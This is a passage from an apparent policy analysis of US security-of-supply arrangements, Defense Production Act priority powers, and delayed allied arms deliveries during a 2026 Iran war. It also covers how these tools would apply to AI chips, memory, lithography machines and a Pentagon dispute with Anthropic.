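Officials did discuss shortages in a much larger group. In September 2022 LaPlante announced a meeting of national armaments directors, the senior weapons buyers in each defense ministry, under the Ukraine Defense Contact Group, which had more than 50 member countries. He hoped the meeting would help "resolve supply chain issues", according to the Department of War. Officials planned to share information on microelectronics, ball bearings, solid rocket motors and sensors, the Department of War reported. Most of those countries had no SOSA. At the meeting, a director could informally raise late amplifier deliveries with a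 Swedish counterpart.

The United States also did a great deal at home, mostly to increase production, and these measures did not depend on the cooperation of foreign governments. Asked at a June 2025 hearing how the DPA could help the country match Russia's output of shells and tanks, William Russell of GAO pointed to the effort to replace what the United States had sent to Ukraine (House Committee on Financial Services, *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, 2025). He said the government had used both ratings and direct investment, and that the money let companies add shifts, buy machinery and build new facilities.

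There is also no public evidence that the SOSAs were used during the 2026 war with Iran. President Trump's June memorandum on munitions dealt with voluntary agreements between companies. American plants do much of the final assembly of the interceptors that ran short, so a request to an ally would probably have been for a component. The Pentagon could have made several such requests without the press learning of them.

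### Quiet success or disuse

This silence may mean that officials are using the arrangements successfully and discreetly, or that they are hardly using them at all.

Discretion would make sense, because a company that has moved an American order forward has no wish to tell its other customers, and an allied government might not want to explain the decision to voters. The Pentagon also has few duties to disclose its informal dealings with allies. GAO's *International Agreements* (2026) reports that the main law on disclosing international agreements does not require the Pentagon to report most non-binding instruments outside the department. That exemption covers the documents themselves, many of which the Pentagon publishes anyway, but requests made under them could easily receive even less attention.

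For the years before 2021, though, disuse explains the lack of reported requests much better than discretion does. Hasik spoke to former heads of the American office responsible for the arrangements and to officials at the Swedish agency that would have received the requests. These people would have known about requests that were kept out of the newspapers. They were willing to discuss the subject, and Greenwalt described the Swedish steel episode in some detail. If formal requests had been common, at least one of them would probably have mentioned a few.

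Greenwalt attributed the lack of use to the fact that most officials who run weapons programs did not know the arrangements existed. A program manager whose radar is waiting for a Swedish amplifier, for example, would call the supplier, then the prime contractor, and perhaps someone senior at the Pentagon, but would not request a procedure they had never heard of.

The Pentagon may also have had little need for the arrangements. They are meant for peacetime as well as for emergencies and armed conflict, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the United States fought two long wars in those years, yet only three foreign interruptions became public. Contracts, spare stocks and second suppliers resolved most of the problems. If the arrangements went unused for lack of need, they might still work well when needed, but if officials have forgotten them, someone would have to explain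 them in the middle of a crisis.

The period since 2021 is harder to judge. The number of partners has more than doubled and munitions have been scarce for years, so governments have had more reason to make requests and more ministries to send them to. The Japanese ministry has written a guide for companies and the Pentagon has promised South Korea faster processing, which suggests that both expect some requests. Many of these may come from allies seeking American goods, as the BIS figures suggest. American requests to allied factories may also have become more common, but only if more program managers know of the arrangements than in Greenwalt's day.

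## Do partners keep their promises when supplies are short or policies differ?

It was easy for Sweden to supply armor steel in 2007 because it had steel to spare and didn't object to its use. In other cases, close allies have let each other down, sometimes because they wanted the goods themselves and sometimes because they disapproved of the intended use. The United States was the supplier in the largest recent shortage, so the evidence is mostly about how it treated its partners' orders, and only indirectly about how they would treat American orders.

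### American deliveries during the Iran war

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. By 30 June American forces had used about $22.3 billion worth of munitions, according to figures from the Pentagon's inspector general reported in Al-Monitor's *US military confirms Iran war has led to munitions shortfall* (2026). Foreign governments had outstanding orders for many of the same weapons.

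*US to delay weapons deliveries to some European countries* (Slattery and Pamuk, 2026) reported in mid-April that American officials had warned several European governments, including some in the Baltic region and Scandinavia, to expect delays to weapons already under contract. Some of these governments had bought through Foreign Military Sales, a program in which the Pentagon buys weapons from the manufacturer and resells them to a foreign customer.

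The Estonian case is the best documented. On 20 April Secretary Hegseth confirmed to Estonia's defense minister, Hanno Pevkur, that the United States had paused deliveries of Javelin anti-tank weapons and of ammunition for HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher. The pause would last at least until the war ended. Pevkur put the value of the delayed goods at tens of millions of euros for the year, according to Estonian World's *Iran conflict*. He said the United States still had stocks but was holding them back to be ready for a long war.

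Elisabeth Braw pointed out in Foreign Policy's *Trump's War Is Damaging U.S. Arms Exports to Allies* (2026) that vocally supporting the war and spending 5.4 percent of GDP on defense had not helped Estonia. She also noted that the United States has a legal right to suspend deliveries. Her article described the deliveries as canceled, but in mid-July the two governments agreed to resume them. In early August, Pevkur expected the ammunition within weeks, according to ERR News' *U.S. weapons paused by Iran conflict set to reach Estonia within weeks*. Deliveries of ATACMS, a missile with a range of up to 300 kilometers that HIMARS can also fire, stayed on hold.

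Other governments received similar warnings. Most entries in the table come from Breaking Defense's *The US is delaying weapon sales to allies* (2026). The Finnish entry comes from Reuters' *Finland and Estonia say US defence deliveries delayed over Middle East war* (2026), and the German one from Anadolu's *US warns allies of weapons delivery delays* (2026).

| Country | Weapons | What happened | SOSA with the US? |
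|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | HIMARS ammunition, Javelin | Paused in April; mostly cleared in July | Yes |
| Lithuania | HIMARS, NASAMS air defense | Warning of delays in April | Yes |
| Finland | Not specified | President confirmed in April that some stock was going elsewhere | Yes |
| Norway | Not specified | Told by 1 May that delays might occur | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Not specified | Warning reported in May | Yes |
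| Japan | 400 Tomahawk cruise missiles | Warning of serious delays | Yes |
| Germany | Tomahawks and their Typhon launchers | Asked for faster delivery; may wait over five years | Yes |
| Poland | Not specified | Warning reported in May | No |
| Taiwan | Not specified | Acting navy secretary confirmed a "pause" on 21 May | No |
| Switzerland | Patriot air defense | Already up to five years late; further delay possible | No |

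Seven of these ten governments had a SOSA, so having one did not protect a country from delay. It might still have shortened the wait, but too few governments have disclosed their expected waits to check this. None seems to have invoked its SOSA publicly.

When Lithuania signed its security of supply arrangement on 27 October 2023, Vice Minister of Defense Greta Monika Tučkutė said the country needed "one more insurance" that its urgent requirements would get quick attention, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence. Pentagon officials assured her that they were doing everything possible to deliver on schedule. Two and a half years later, the Pentagon told its European customers to expect serious delays to several missile systems that Lithuania uses, Via Baltica reported.

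*Europe paid for the weapons. America kept them* (Aris, 2026) argues that a SOSA was little help with the delayed weapons because it can only improve a customer's place in a factory's queue, and manufacturers had already built them. In a Foreign Military Sale, the Pentagon receives the goods first and can keep them. Even if the factory still had to make the weapons, the customer would have needed the Pentagon to sponsor a priority rating that competed with the Pentagon's own orders.

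It is also hard to say that the United States broke a promise. The US-Swedish annex leaves each government the final decision on priorities in its own territory, and the other arrangements probably have similar wording. An ally that kept its own factories' output in a crisis could make the same argument.

Customers will probably still face a long queue after the fighting ends. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States had fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks and might not rebuild its stock until 2030 or 2031, according to Breaking Defense. It did not expect the Patriot stock to recover before mid-2029. In November the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon had no "overarching plan" for monitoring and replacing what it had used, according to Al-Monitor's *Pentagon lacks unified plan to rebuild stockpiles drained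 by Iran war* (2026). Without such a plan, the department will struggle to give customers reliable new delivery dates.

### Who moves to the front

On 20 June 2024 the United States put Ukraine ahead of its other customers for Patriot and Norwegian-American NASAMS air defense missiles. John Kirby, the National Security Council's spokesman, called it a "difficult but necessary decision" in a briefing published by the White House (2024). Ukraine would get hundreds of missiles, enough for its needs over the next 16 months, and the other buyers would wait, according to Federal Times' *White House redirects air defense interceptors to embattled Ukraine* (2024). ABC News' *US will redirect air defense interceptor missiles to Ukraine* reported that Kirby would not name those buyers or say how many there were.

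Ukraine moved ahead of other buyers without a SOSA, the agreement that is supposed to support such requests. The Biden administration gave it priority because it wanted to stop Russia from destroying Ukraine's power stations. Some of the buyers who waited probably had SOSAs, but Kirby did not say, so this is impossible to confirm.

Ukraine did not keep its priority for deliveries. In July 2025 the Trump administration suspended deliveries that included Patriot missiles, according to OSW's *America first* (2025), an analysis from a Warsaw research institute. The same year, the administration moved Switzerland's Patriot deliveries back so that Ukraine could have urgent supplies. In April 2026 the Iran war delayed weapons again, including some that European governments had paid for on Ukraine's behalf, Aris reported. Ukraine moved forward twice and back twice in less than two years, depending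 on what the American government most wanted to do with the missiles at the time.

That discretion is now official policy. An executive order of February 2026 replaced the "first-come, first-served" approach to arms sales, according to *Implications of Trump's Arms Sales Strategy* (Fang, 2026), a policy brief from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation. The United States will favor partners that have invested in their own defense, have a role or location important to American military plans, or "contribute to our economic security". Holding a SOSA is not one of the criteria. Estonia should have done well on at least the first criterion, yet it still had to wait, so even a favored customer ranks behind American forces in a war.

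The mask shortage of April 2020 also suggests that SOSAs had little to do with who got help. The Federal Emergency Management Agency exempted both Canada and Mexico from its export ban under the DPA, although only Canada had a supply memorandum with the United States. Hasik describes the two countries as important trading partners, which better explains the exemptions. Both were closely tied to American factories and hospitals and could have done serious damage by retaliating. The supply arrangements were written for defense goods, so a partner such as Italy would have had a weak claim to masks anyway.

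### Disagreements over use

Even when goods are plentiful, a government may restrict how a customer uses or resells them. In 2018, Germany's ban on arms exports to Saudi Arabia held up French weapons that contained German parts.

France and Germany had already agreed, in the Debré-Schmidt agreement of 1971, that neither government would normally prevent the other from exporting weapons they had developed together. According to an analysis that Hasik quotes, the agreement worked well until the Saudi ban. The six-nation framework agreement of 2000 also bound both countries, but it ruled out only needless obstruction, and Germany could argue that stopping arms for Saudi Arabia was not needless. France had grounds to complain under these agreements, but they did not get the components delivered.

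The ban also hurt companies in other countries whose products contained German parts. The largest case was the Eurofighter combat aircraft, which Britain builds with Germany, Italy and Spain. Germany did not drop its objection to selling more of them to Saudi Arabia until January 2024. Other European governments had similar policies, and Hasik lists Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and both main regions of Belgium as having stopped arms exports to Saudi Arabia by 2016 because of the war in Yemen.

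The dispute also hurt Germany, because the lack of a working export agreement slowed Franco-German plans for a new tank and a new combat aircraft, according to Hasik. In October 2019 the two governments agreed on a more precise rule, under which Germany would normally not object to the export of a French weapon if German parts made up less than 20 percent of its value. That rule covers a French missile with a few German components but not a jointly built tank.

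Germany gave Ukraine Gepard anti-aircraft guns and wanted to send about 12,400 rounds of Swiss-made ammunition for them. It needed Switzerland's consent because it had promised, when it bought the rounds years earlier, not to pass them on without it. Switzerland refused in the spring of 2022 and again in November. Its government said that Swiss law barred exports of war materiel to a country at war and that neutrality required it to treat Russia and Ukraine alike. In 2003 it had released the oscillators for American bombs by classifying them as dual-use goods, but anti-aircraft ammunition has no civilian use.

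An agreement did matter in the Swiss case, but it worked against the customer. The ammunition was already in German warehouses, so priority at a Swiss factory would not have helped. Germany responded by paying the arms company Rheinmetall to set up a production line in Germany, which delivered its first rounds for Ukraine in September 2023. Swiss manufacturers lost that business and probably some of their appeal to other European armies.

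A SOSA would have helped little in either dispute, because a government that signs one can still refuse an export license. In a shortage, a buyer may be able to get supplies by paying more or accepting later delivery, but neither would have persuaded Germany to arm Saudi Arabia or Switzerland to set aside its neutrality law.

### Why keep a promise nobody can enforce?

Hasik argues that SOSAs signal a close relationship. If so, an American official can infer from a signature that the country asking for help deserves a real effort. Legislatures and some companies wanted the arrangements in writing as a mutual acknowledgment of that relationship. Hasik also thinks concern for reputation partly replaces court enforcement, because a government that lets a partner down may not get good supply deals later.

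Signing a SOSA is weak evidence of a partner's commitment, because a less committed government might sign one too. A government gives up very little by signing and, at least in the Swedish case, can withdraw with six months' notice. The United States signed ten between 2021 and 2024, with countries as different as Denmark and India. The decades of joint work behind the Swedish arrangement are probably better evidence of Swedish goodwill than the document.

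The argument from reputation is stronger, and a simple model of repeated dealings shows when it should hold. Suppose an allied government has promised to send the United States goods that it now wants to keep. Let G be its one-time gain from keeping them, and V the yearly value of its relationship with the United States, which it would lose by breaking the promise. Let d be the weight it puts on next year compared with this year. If d is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, and a dollar the year after 81 cents.

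The relationship is then worth dV next year, d²V the year after, and so on. These amounts add up to dV/(1 − d), so the ally does better by keeping its promise if

G < dV/(1 − d)

With d = 0.9, the right-hand side is 9V, so the ally will give up a gain worth as much as nine years of the relationship. With d = 0.5, the right-hand side is V, or one year's value. If the relationship is worth $1 billion a year and the goods are worth $3 billion to the ally, it will send them when d = 0.9 and keep them when d = 0.5. The break-even value of d is G/(G + V), which is 0.75 here.

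The condition fits the cases reasonably well. In 2007 Sweden gave up very little by delaying some Chinese phone towers, so even a moderately valuable relationship was reason enough to do so. In 2026 the United States would have had to send abroad ammunition that its own troops might need within weeks, which few governments would do to please a customer.

But the calculation assumes that one refusal ends the relationship for good, and the reaction to the American delays was much milder. Estonia's defense ministry signed a contract with Lockheed Martin for three more HIMARS launchers in April, the same month the United States paused the ammunition deliveries. According to an analyst's figures in Breaking Defense, the State Department had approved 83 foreign military sales worth about $102 billion for the year by late spring, a record pace. Governments negotiate such sales for years, so these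 approvals mostly reflect decisions from before the war, but no large group of customers had left.

The table shows how much a milder reaction weakens the incentive to keep a promise.

| What the ally loses by refusing | Largest gain it would give up, d = 0.9 | Largest gain it would give up, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole relationship, permanently | 9V | V |
| The whole relationship, for three years | 2.4V | 0.9V |
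| A tenth of the relationship, permanently | 0.9V | 0.1V |

In the example, even a patient ally would keep the $3 billion of goods if it expected the Americans to forgive it after three years, because 2.4V is only $2.4 billion.

Customers had two good reasons to be lenient in 2026. Many understood why the United States had put its own needs first. Pevkur found the decision unwelcome but understandable, and Tom Karako, a missile defense specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said he could not bring himself to call it wrong. Customers also had few alternatives. A country that owns HIMARS launchers needs ammunition that fits them, and the other air defense systems that can stop ballistic missiles have long waiting lists too.

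Some buyers looked elsewhere. Switzerland was considering cancelling its Patriots and preferred that any additional system be made in Europe. Denmark had chosen the French-Italian SAMP/T over Patriot in late 2025, which Karako attributes to the length of the American queue. Elias Yousif of the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, also mentions President Trump's threats to invade Greenland. The two motives are hard to separate, but both would make a government value its supply relationship with the United States less.

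A supplier with no real competitor would benefit from the same leniency. If the Dutch government let ASML serve another customer first, American chipmakers would still have to buy their most advanced machines from ASML. The United States would need some other way to penalize the refusal.

### How AI progress would change the calculation

If AI made the economy grow much faster, G, d and V would all change. G would probably rise. If output doubled every year, as in Binder's estimate, a country that delayed its own build-out by a year would from then on produce half as much as it would have without the delay. An ally with a use for the chips would therefore give up much more by exporting them than it would today. The gain from keeping them would also last for years, so the model would understate it by treating it as a one-time gain.

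This applies only to an ally that can use the chips. A country without strong AI models, spare electricity or data centers would gain mainly by selling the chips to someone else. Its G would be the difference between the American price and the best other offer. In a race, a rival or a rich third country might bid very high, so even this more limited gain could be large.

The weight d reflects both the ally's patience and the chance that the relationship will still matter next year. If an ally values next year's benefits at 95 percent of this year's and thinks the relationship has a 95 percent chance of continuing, d is about 0.9. If it comes to think that chance is only 53 percent, d falls to about 0.5, although the ally is as patient as before. In the example above, that change alone would be enough for the ally to keep the goods.

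Fast AI progress could easily produce such a belief. The leader might learn to make the machines itself, or grow so large that no single partner mattered. Once the leader no longer needs a partner's factories, it has less reason to reward the partner for past help. A partner that expected this in 2030 would have little reason to make sacrifices in 2029. If both sides were sure of the date, the leader would expect a refusal in 2029 and have less reason to be generous in 2028. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so cooperation could break down now. Uncertainty about the date makes this less likely, because there is always some chance that the partner will need the relationship for another year.

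Ministers may give the future even less weight (a lower d) than their countries do. A minister who faces an election in six months loses support immediately for closing a local data center project and may be out of office when the United States returns the favor.

V could rise or fall. If the leader shares its AI systems, or the wealth they create, access to them could become more valuable every year. If the value of the relationship grows by a fraction g each year, the ally stands to lose dV/(1 − d(1 + g)), as long as d(1 + g) is below 1. With d = 0.5 and growth of 50 percent a year, this comes to 2V, twice as much as without growth. If the value doubled every year at the same d, each future year would count as much as the one before, and the total would keep rising for as long as the growth lasted.

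A low d therefore need not lead to a refusal if the ally expects to share in the growth. But that condition is hard to meet, because the leader's offer of a share is itself an unenforceable promise, and the leader's temptation to keep everything grows with the economy. An ally would have to judge the offer partly by how the leader has treated its partners before, including how it handled their ammunition orders in 2026.

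### Dependence on American protection

A reasonable reply to this pessimism is that the countries whose factories an AI leader most needs also depend on the United States for their defense. For Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, V includes much more than trade, and few governments would risk losing American military protection over memory chips. Europe's dependence is growing too, because its armies need more weapons and are replacing old ones with American models, according to Bruegel, a Brussels think tank.

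The reply works if the ally believes that a refusal would put the protection at risk. Suppose the ally values trade with the United States at $1 billion a year and protection at $25 billion. If it sees a 10 percent chance that refusing would end the protection, V rises by $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion. With d = 0.5, that just outweighs the $3 billion it would gain by keeping the goods. If it sees only a 5 percent chance, V is $2.25 billion, and the ally keeps the goods.

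A 10 percent chance may be too high. The United States has bases in Japan and South Korea largely for its own purposes, and abandoning them over a late delivery would hurt it badly. A smaller threat would be easier to believe. Under the February 2026 executive order, for example, the United States could move a helpful chip supplier up the queue for Patriots because it contributes to American economic security, and move an unhelpful one down. Mexico's response to Pentagon pressure in 2020 suggests that such threats can work without being stated openly.

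The United States may have less leverage than this suggests. *US defence export strategy has a credibility problem*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, questions the White House's assumption that it can shape foreign demand for American weapons. Michael Carpenter of the International Institute for Strategic Studies told Breaking Defense that customers now ask whether another unexpected American war would delay their purchases by one, two or five years. A place near the front of the queue is worth less if the United States may take the weapons anyway. Some Europeans have another reason for doubt. Bruegel reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, has repeatedly argued that American weapons should go first to American forces and to allies in Asia.

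A threat that increases an ally's need for protection can also increase its own need for the goods it supplies. If China threatened to attack Taiwan, the Taiwanese and Japanese governments would value American help more than ever, but they would also want chips for their own missiles and drones, and might be unsure that American replacements would arrive. In May 2026, while the United States was fighting Iran, Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao told senators that arms sales to Taiwan would continue "when the administration deems necessary".

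## Would the arrangements cover the goods an AI leader needs?

Taiwan and the United States have no SOSA to support Taiwanese requests for American weapons or American requests for Taiwanese chips. Yet almost every order for advanced AI processors depends on factories in Taiwan.

Suppose an American AI laboratory is building a data center in Texas and orders 100,000 processors from Nvidia, the California company that designs most of the chips used for AI. Nvidia has no chip factories, so TSMC makes the processors, using Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, and attaches memory from South Korea. The data center also needs transformers and generators. A shortage at any of these suppliers can hold up the project, so priority helps only if it applies to the supplier with the longest queue.

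### Chips from Taiwan

TSMC made about 90 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips in 2025. It also does most of the advanced packaging, which mounts a processor and its memory close together on a single base. Packaging has at times been scarcer than the chips.

Taiwan's government could order TSMC to favor an American customer only after an emergency decree, and perhaps not even then. The government has some informal influence because a state fund owns about 6 percent of TSMC, but a stake that small does not give it control over the production schedule.

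The lack of a SOSA may matter less than it seems, because American companies already place most of TSMC's orders. North American customers, including Nvidia, Apple and AMD, provided about three-quarters of its revenue in 2025. If TSMC moved the laboratory's order forward, the customer that had to wait would probably be American too. Washington might still want the order moved, for instance to get AI processors ahead of phone chips, but it could resolve much of that domestically.

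### Memory from South Korea

SK Hynix and Samsung made about 80 percent of high-bandwidth memory in 2025. South Korea has a security of supply arrangement, and a Pentagon request could probably cover memory stacks because the usual exclusion applies only to finished commercial goods.

However, the order would have to be the Pentagon's. The Department of War describes SOSAs as a way to seek priority for its own contracts, subcontracts and orders. Memory for a military computing center would easily qualify, but memory for the laboratory in Texas would qualify only if the Pentagon was buying the processors or had adopted the project as a defense program.

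The memory also has to go to Taiwan for packaging. If Korean memory stacks reached TSMC's packaging plant a month early and the plant had no free capacity, they would sit in a warehouse. The arrangement with Seoul is therefore worth less without one with Taipei, except when memory is the scarcest part.

### Machines from the Netherlands

ASML makes all of the world's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. In 2025 it sold fewer than 50, to a handful of chipmakers, for roughly $200 million or more each. The machines are commercial products, but they are hardly "commonly available" in the Netherlands, so the exclusion probably does not apply.

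Of the four chipmaking partners, only the Netherlands has a published code. The Government of the Netherlands' *Code of Conduct establishing NL DPAS* (2021) requires a member to do "all it reasonably can" to give preference to contracts that support Pentagon programs. This is stronger than the Swedish code's duty to negotiate. Any company with a registered office in the Netherlands may join, so ASML is eligible, but it isn't clear whether ASML has joined.

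Suppose ASML has signed the code, Intel and Samsung are both waiting for a machine, and the Pentagon asks ASML to serve Intel first. ASML can decline if nobody will compensate it for its losses. It can also decline if the request "would seriously imperil future client-customer relations", which would be easy to argue about a customer as important as Samsung. ASML could therefore still decide almost every case for itself.

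The code also covers only those contracts with the Pentagon or an American company that would carry a DPAS rating if the supplier were in the United States. A machine for TSMC's American subsidiary might qualify, but one for its plants in Taiwan would not, even if those plants were making the laboratory's processors. Samsung uses EUV machines to make memory, so moving Intel ahead of it might speed up delivery of the laboratory's logic chips but delay its memory.

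The Dutch government keeps the final decision on priorities, as in the Swedish annex. The Dutch Goods Availability Act might let the government order ASML to serve an ally, but nobody has tried to use it that way.

### Materials, power equipment and robot parts

Japanese companies make about 90 percent of the most advanced photoresist. The US-Japanese arrangement probably covers it, since these arrangements normally include raw materials. Japan has no code, but a state-backed fund bought JSR, one of the main producers, in 2024. Tokyo may therefore have more power over JSR as an owner than it has under its emergency laws.

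Power equipment comes from many more places. The United States imported about 80 percent of its large power transformers in 2025, with Mexico and South Korea among the main sources. Mexico has no SOSA. A transformer built for a particular site is probably not a commonly available item, while a standard model might be. Large gas turbines come mainly from GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. GE Vernova builds them in South Carolina, where DPAS applies.

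If the laboratory's owners also wanted to build robots, they would need precision gears for the joints. The Japanese company Nabtesco makes about 60 percent of those used in larger industrial robots. They would also need strong magnets for the motors. China makes about 90 percent of rare-earth magnets, and no arrangement with an ally can secure that supply.

The shares in the table are approximate figures for 2025.

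| Item | Main source and share | SOSA | Code | Excluded as a commercial good? | Can the host government compel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic chips | TSMC, Taiwan, 90% | No | No | Does not arise | Only under an emergency decree |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea, 80% | Yes | None published | Probably not | In war, or to relieve a shortage at home |
| EUV machines | ASML, Netherlands, 100% | Yes | Yes, but ASML's membership is unclear | Probably not | Perhaps, but untested for an ally |
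| Advanced photoresist | Japanese companies, 90% | Yes | None published | Probably not | Mainly after an attack on Japan |
| Large transformers | Imports, 80% of US supply | South Korea yes, Mexico no | None published | Standard models might be | Varies by country |
| Gears for larger robots | Nabtesco, Japan, 60% | Yes | None published | Probably not | Mainly after an attack on Japan |

The commercial exclusion is a minor obstacle because most of these goods are components, materials or machines built to order, and none of them is commonly available in a real shortage. The bigger problems are that Taiwan has no arrangement and that private buyers do not qualify for help under the existing ones.

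### Factories and chip designers in the United States

DPAS applies to TSMC's plants in Arizona, which began volume production in late 2024. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer made there for Blackwell, Nvidia's main AI processor at the time. A rated order would normally go first to Nvidia, which owns the design and would have to pass the rating on to TSMC.

The rating would then stop applying at the border. When production of Blackwell chips began in Arizona, the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC and the packaging company Amkor both planned to package chips in Arizona, but Amkor did not expect to start production until 2028. High-bandwidth memory has a similar gap. Micron, the only large American maker, had about a fifth of the market in 2025 but produced this memory mainly in Taiwan and Japan.

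DPAS applies to Nvidia because the company is based in California, even though TSMC makes most of its chips abroad. If the U.S. government placed a rated order for 50,000 processors, Nvidia would have to fill it ahead of its unrated orders, using the next chips TSMC delivered. AMD and Broadcom, which also design AI chips in California, have the same duty.

Washington can therefore decide who gets most of the world's finished AI processors without asking any ally. But it needs allied governments if it wants TSMC to make AI chips ahead of other products, or SK Hynix to send memory sooner. Using its power would also harm some allies, because it would delay some of Nvidia's deliveries to data centers in Europe, Japan and South Korea.

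Chips that a company designs for itself are harder to obtain under these arrangements. Amazon, for example, uses its Trainium processors mainly in its own data centers and rents out the computing. The DPAS exemption for items that a firm makes only for its own use might let Amazon refuse to sell the processors. But DPAS also covers services, so the government could place a rated order for the computing.

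### Can a private data center get a rating?

The laboratory's order would get a rating only if its project counted as national defense. The Defense Production Act (DPA) defines this as programs for military and energy production or construction, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and assistance to foreign countries' armed forces or critical infrastructure. It also covers emergency preparedness and protecting and restoring critical infrastructure at home. The DPAS regulation lists approved programs based on this definition, and a data center would have to fit one of them.

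A Pentagon contract is the most obvious route. Suppose the laboratory has a contract to provide computing to the Pentagon, and the work requires 2,000 of its 100,000 processors. The contract's rating would not cover the other 98,000, because a firm may not use a rating to get more than the rated work requires. It might not cover the 2,000 either. DPAS treats capital equipment used to furnish services as production equipment if it costs at least $2,500 and should last more than a year. A processor that costs tens of thousands of dollars meets both conditions, so the laboratory would need specific authority to rate its order. The Pentagon could avoid this problem by buying the processors itself.

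The case for prioritizing the data center's power supply is stronger, since the definition includes energy production and construction. Section 101(c) of the act also allows priority for equipment needed to build or maintain energy facilities. The President must find that the equipment is scarce, critical and essential, and that the work cannot reasonably go ahead without using this authority. A new gas plant beside the data center might meet that test if its turbines would otherwise take years to arrive. The processors would not, since they only consume energy.

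The laboratory could also argue that the data center is critical infrastructure. The act's definition covers systems so vital that losing them would have "a debilitating impact on national security", and it counts economic security as part of national security. A data center that already ran hospitals' records or the power grid's controls would be a good candidate. A new one for training AI models fits less easily, because the act refers to protecting and restoring infrastructure, which suggests that the infrastructure must already exist. The Secretary of Homeland Security could still approve it by reading the act generously, and a court would probably be reluctant to overrule a finding about national defense.

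Generous readings of the Defense Production Act (DPA) have plenty of precedent. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have used an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" to subsidize industries they favor. In October 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would use DPA funding to increase gasoline and diesel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*, 2026). Unlike these subsidies, a priority rating for one AI laboratory would push other customers back in the queue, and its competitors would have good reason to sue.

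If Homeland Security approved the project as critical infrastructure, Nvidia would have to honor the laboratory's priority rating. But the laboratory would still need the Pentagon as a customer or sponsor before it could ask the South Korean or Dutch government for help.

### The Pentagon's claims on AI companies

So far the US government has been more interested in getting AI for itself than in getting chips for AI companies. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Pentagon to seek agreements with cloud companies and data center operators for priority access to computing in a national emergency. DPAS already lets the government place rated orders for computing services, so an agreement would mainly help by settling the price, the security rules and the technical connections in advance. The agreements could be clauses in ordinary contracts, and the public might never learn of them.

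That access could hurt the laboratory in an emergency. If the Pentagon took a tenth of the Texas data center's computing, the laboratory would have less for its own research unless it could get more processors.

The Pentagon went further on 24 February 2026, when Secretary Hegseth met Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Officials threatened to invoke the DPA if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Anthropic refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

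The Pentagon's power under the act depended on what it wanted to compel. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) examined several possible demands. If the Pentagon only wanted its requests to Claude answered before those of other customers, its power was well established. It would get the same product as everyone else, but sooner.

Demanding Claude without the contractual limits was harder to justify. The government could argue that Claude without those limits was the same product on different terms, and that the allocation power lets the President set conditions. Anthropic could reply that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone, and DPAS normally lets a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief on Anthropic's side, thought the broad wording of the allocation power arguably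 favored the government.

An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would have had an even weaker legal basis, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The order might also have violated the First Amendment if training decisions count as expression, which courts have not settled.

President Biden had earlier used the act's information-gathering powers to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests, in an executive order that his successor rescinded. That precedent makes it difficult to argue that the act does not apply to AI at all, but the order imposed only a duty to report, which is much milder than a duty to supply.

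The Pentagon did not carry out its DPA threat when the deadline passed. On 27 February Hegseth instead told his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The department canceled its contracts with the company and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Courts have disagreed about the designation. A federal judge in California found that it was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism rather than a response to a credible threat, as Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reported. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation in a separate case under a different statute. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, which was still pending in November.

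Neither case decided how far the DPA reaches, so the legal questions Rozenshtein raised remain open. The designation may affect supply more than the threat does, because a laboratory that the Pentagon has excluded from its contracts will struggle to find a sponsor there for its chip orders. If the country's best AI developer is not its government's preferred supplier, it cannot expect much help from DPAS or the SOSAs.

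The threat also drew criticism from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, who warned that turning the act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The consensus held at least until April, when a House committee unanimously approved the long-term renewal bill.

### Putting American chip buyers first

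Congress has considered a much simpler way for the laboratory to get ahead of foreign customers. In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to its annual defense bill. The act would have given American buyers first claim on advanced AI chips without requiring a finding that their projects served national defense.

Descriptions of the bill differ on how many foreign buyers it would have affected. According to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025), companies selling chips abroad would have had to fill all outstanding American orders and could not have offered foreign customers a better price. But the same article quotes the bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, saying it applied to exports to China and other adversaries. MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, from an advocacy group, also describes a rule for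 sales to "countries of concern".

The difference matters to allies because the broader version would put a Korean data center behind every American customer in Nvidia's queue, while the United States asked Korean factories to deliver memory chips faster. Under the narrower version, the data center would keep its place.

Critics objected to the basic mechanism. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* describes it as a right of first refusal, which lets an American customer buy chips that a foreign customer was about to get. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that foreign buyers would probably be willing to pay less, knowing they could lose any deal at the last minute. This concern is reasonable in a normal market but less convincing in a severe shortage, when Nvidia can sell every processor it gets from TSMC.

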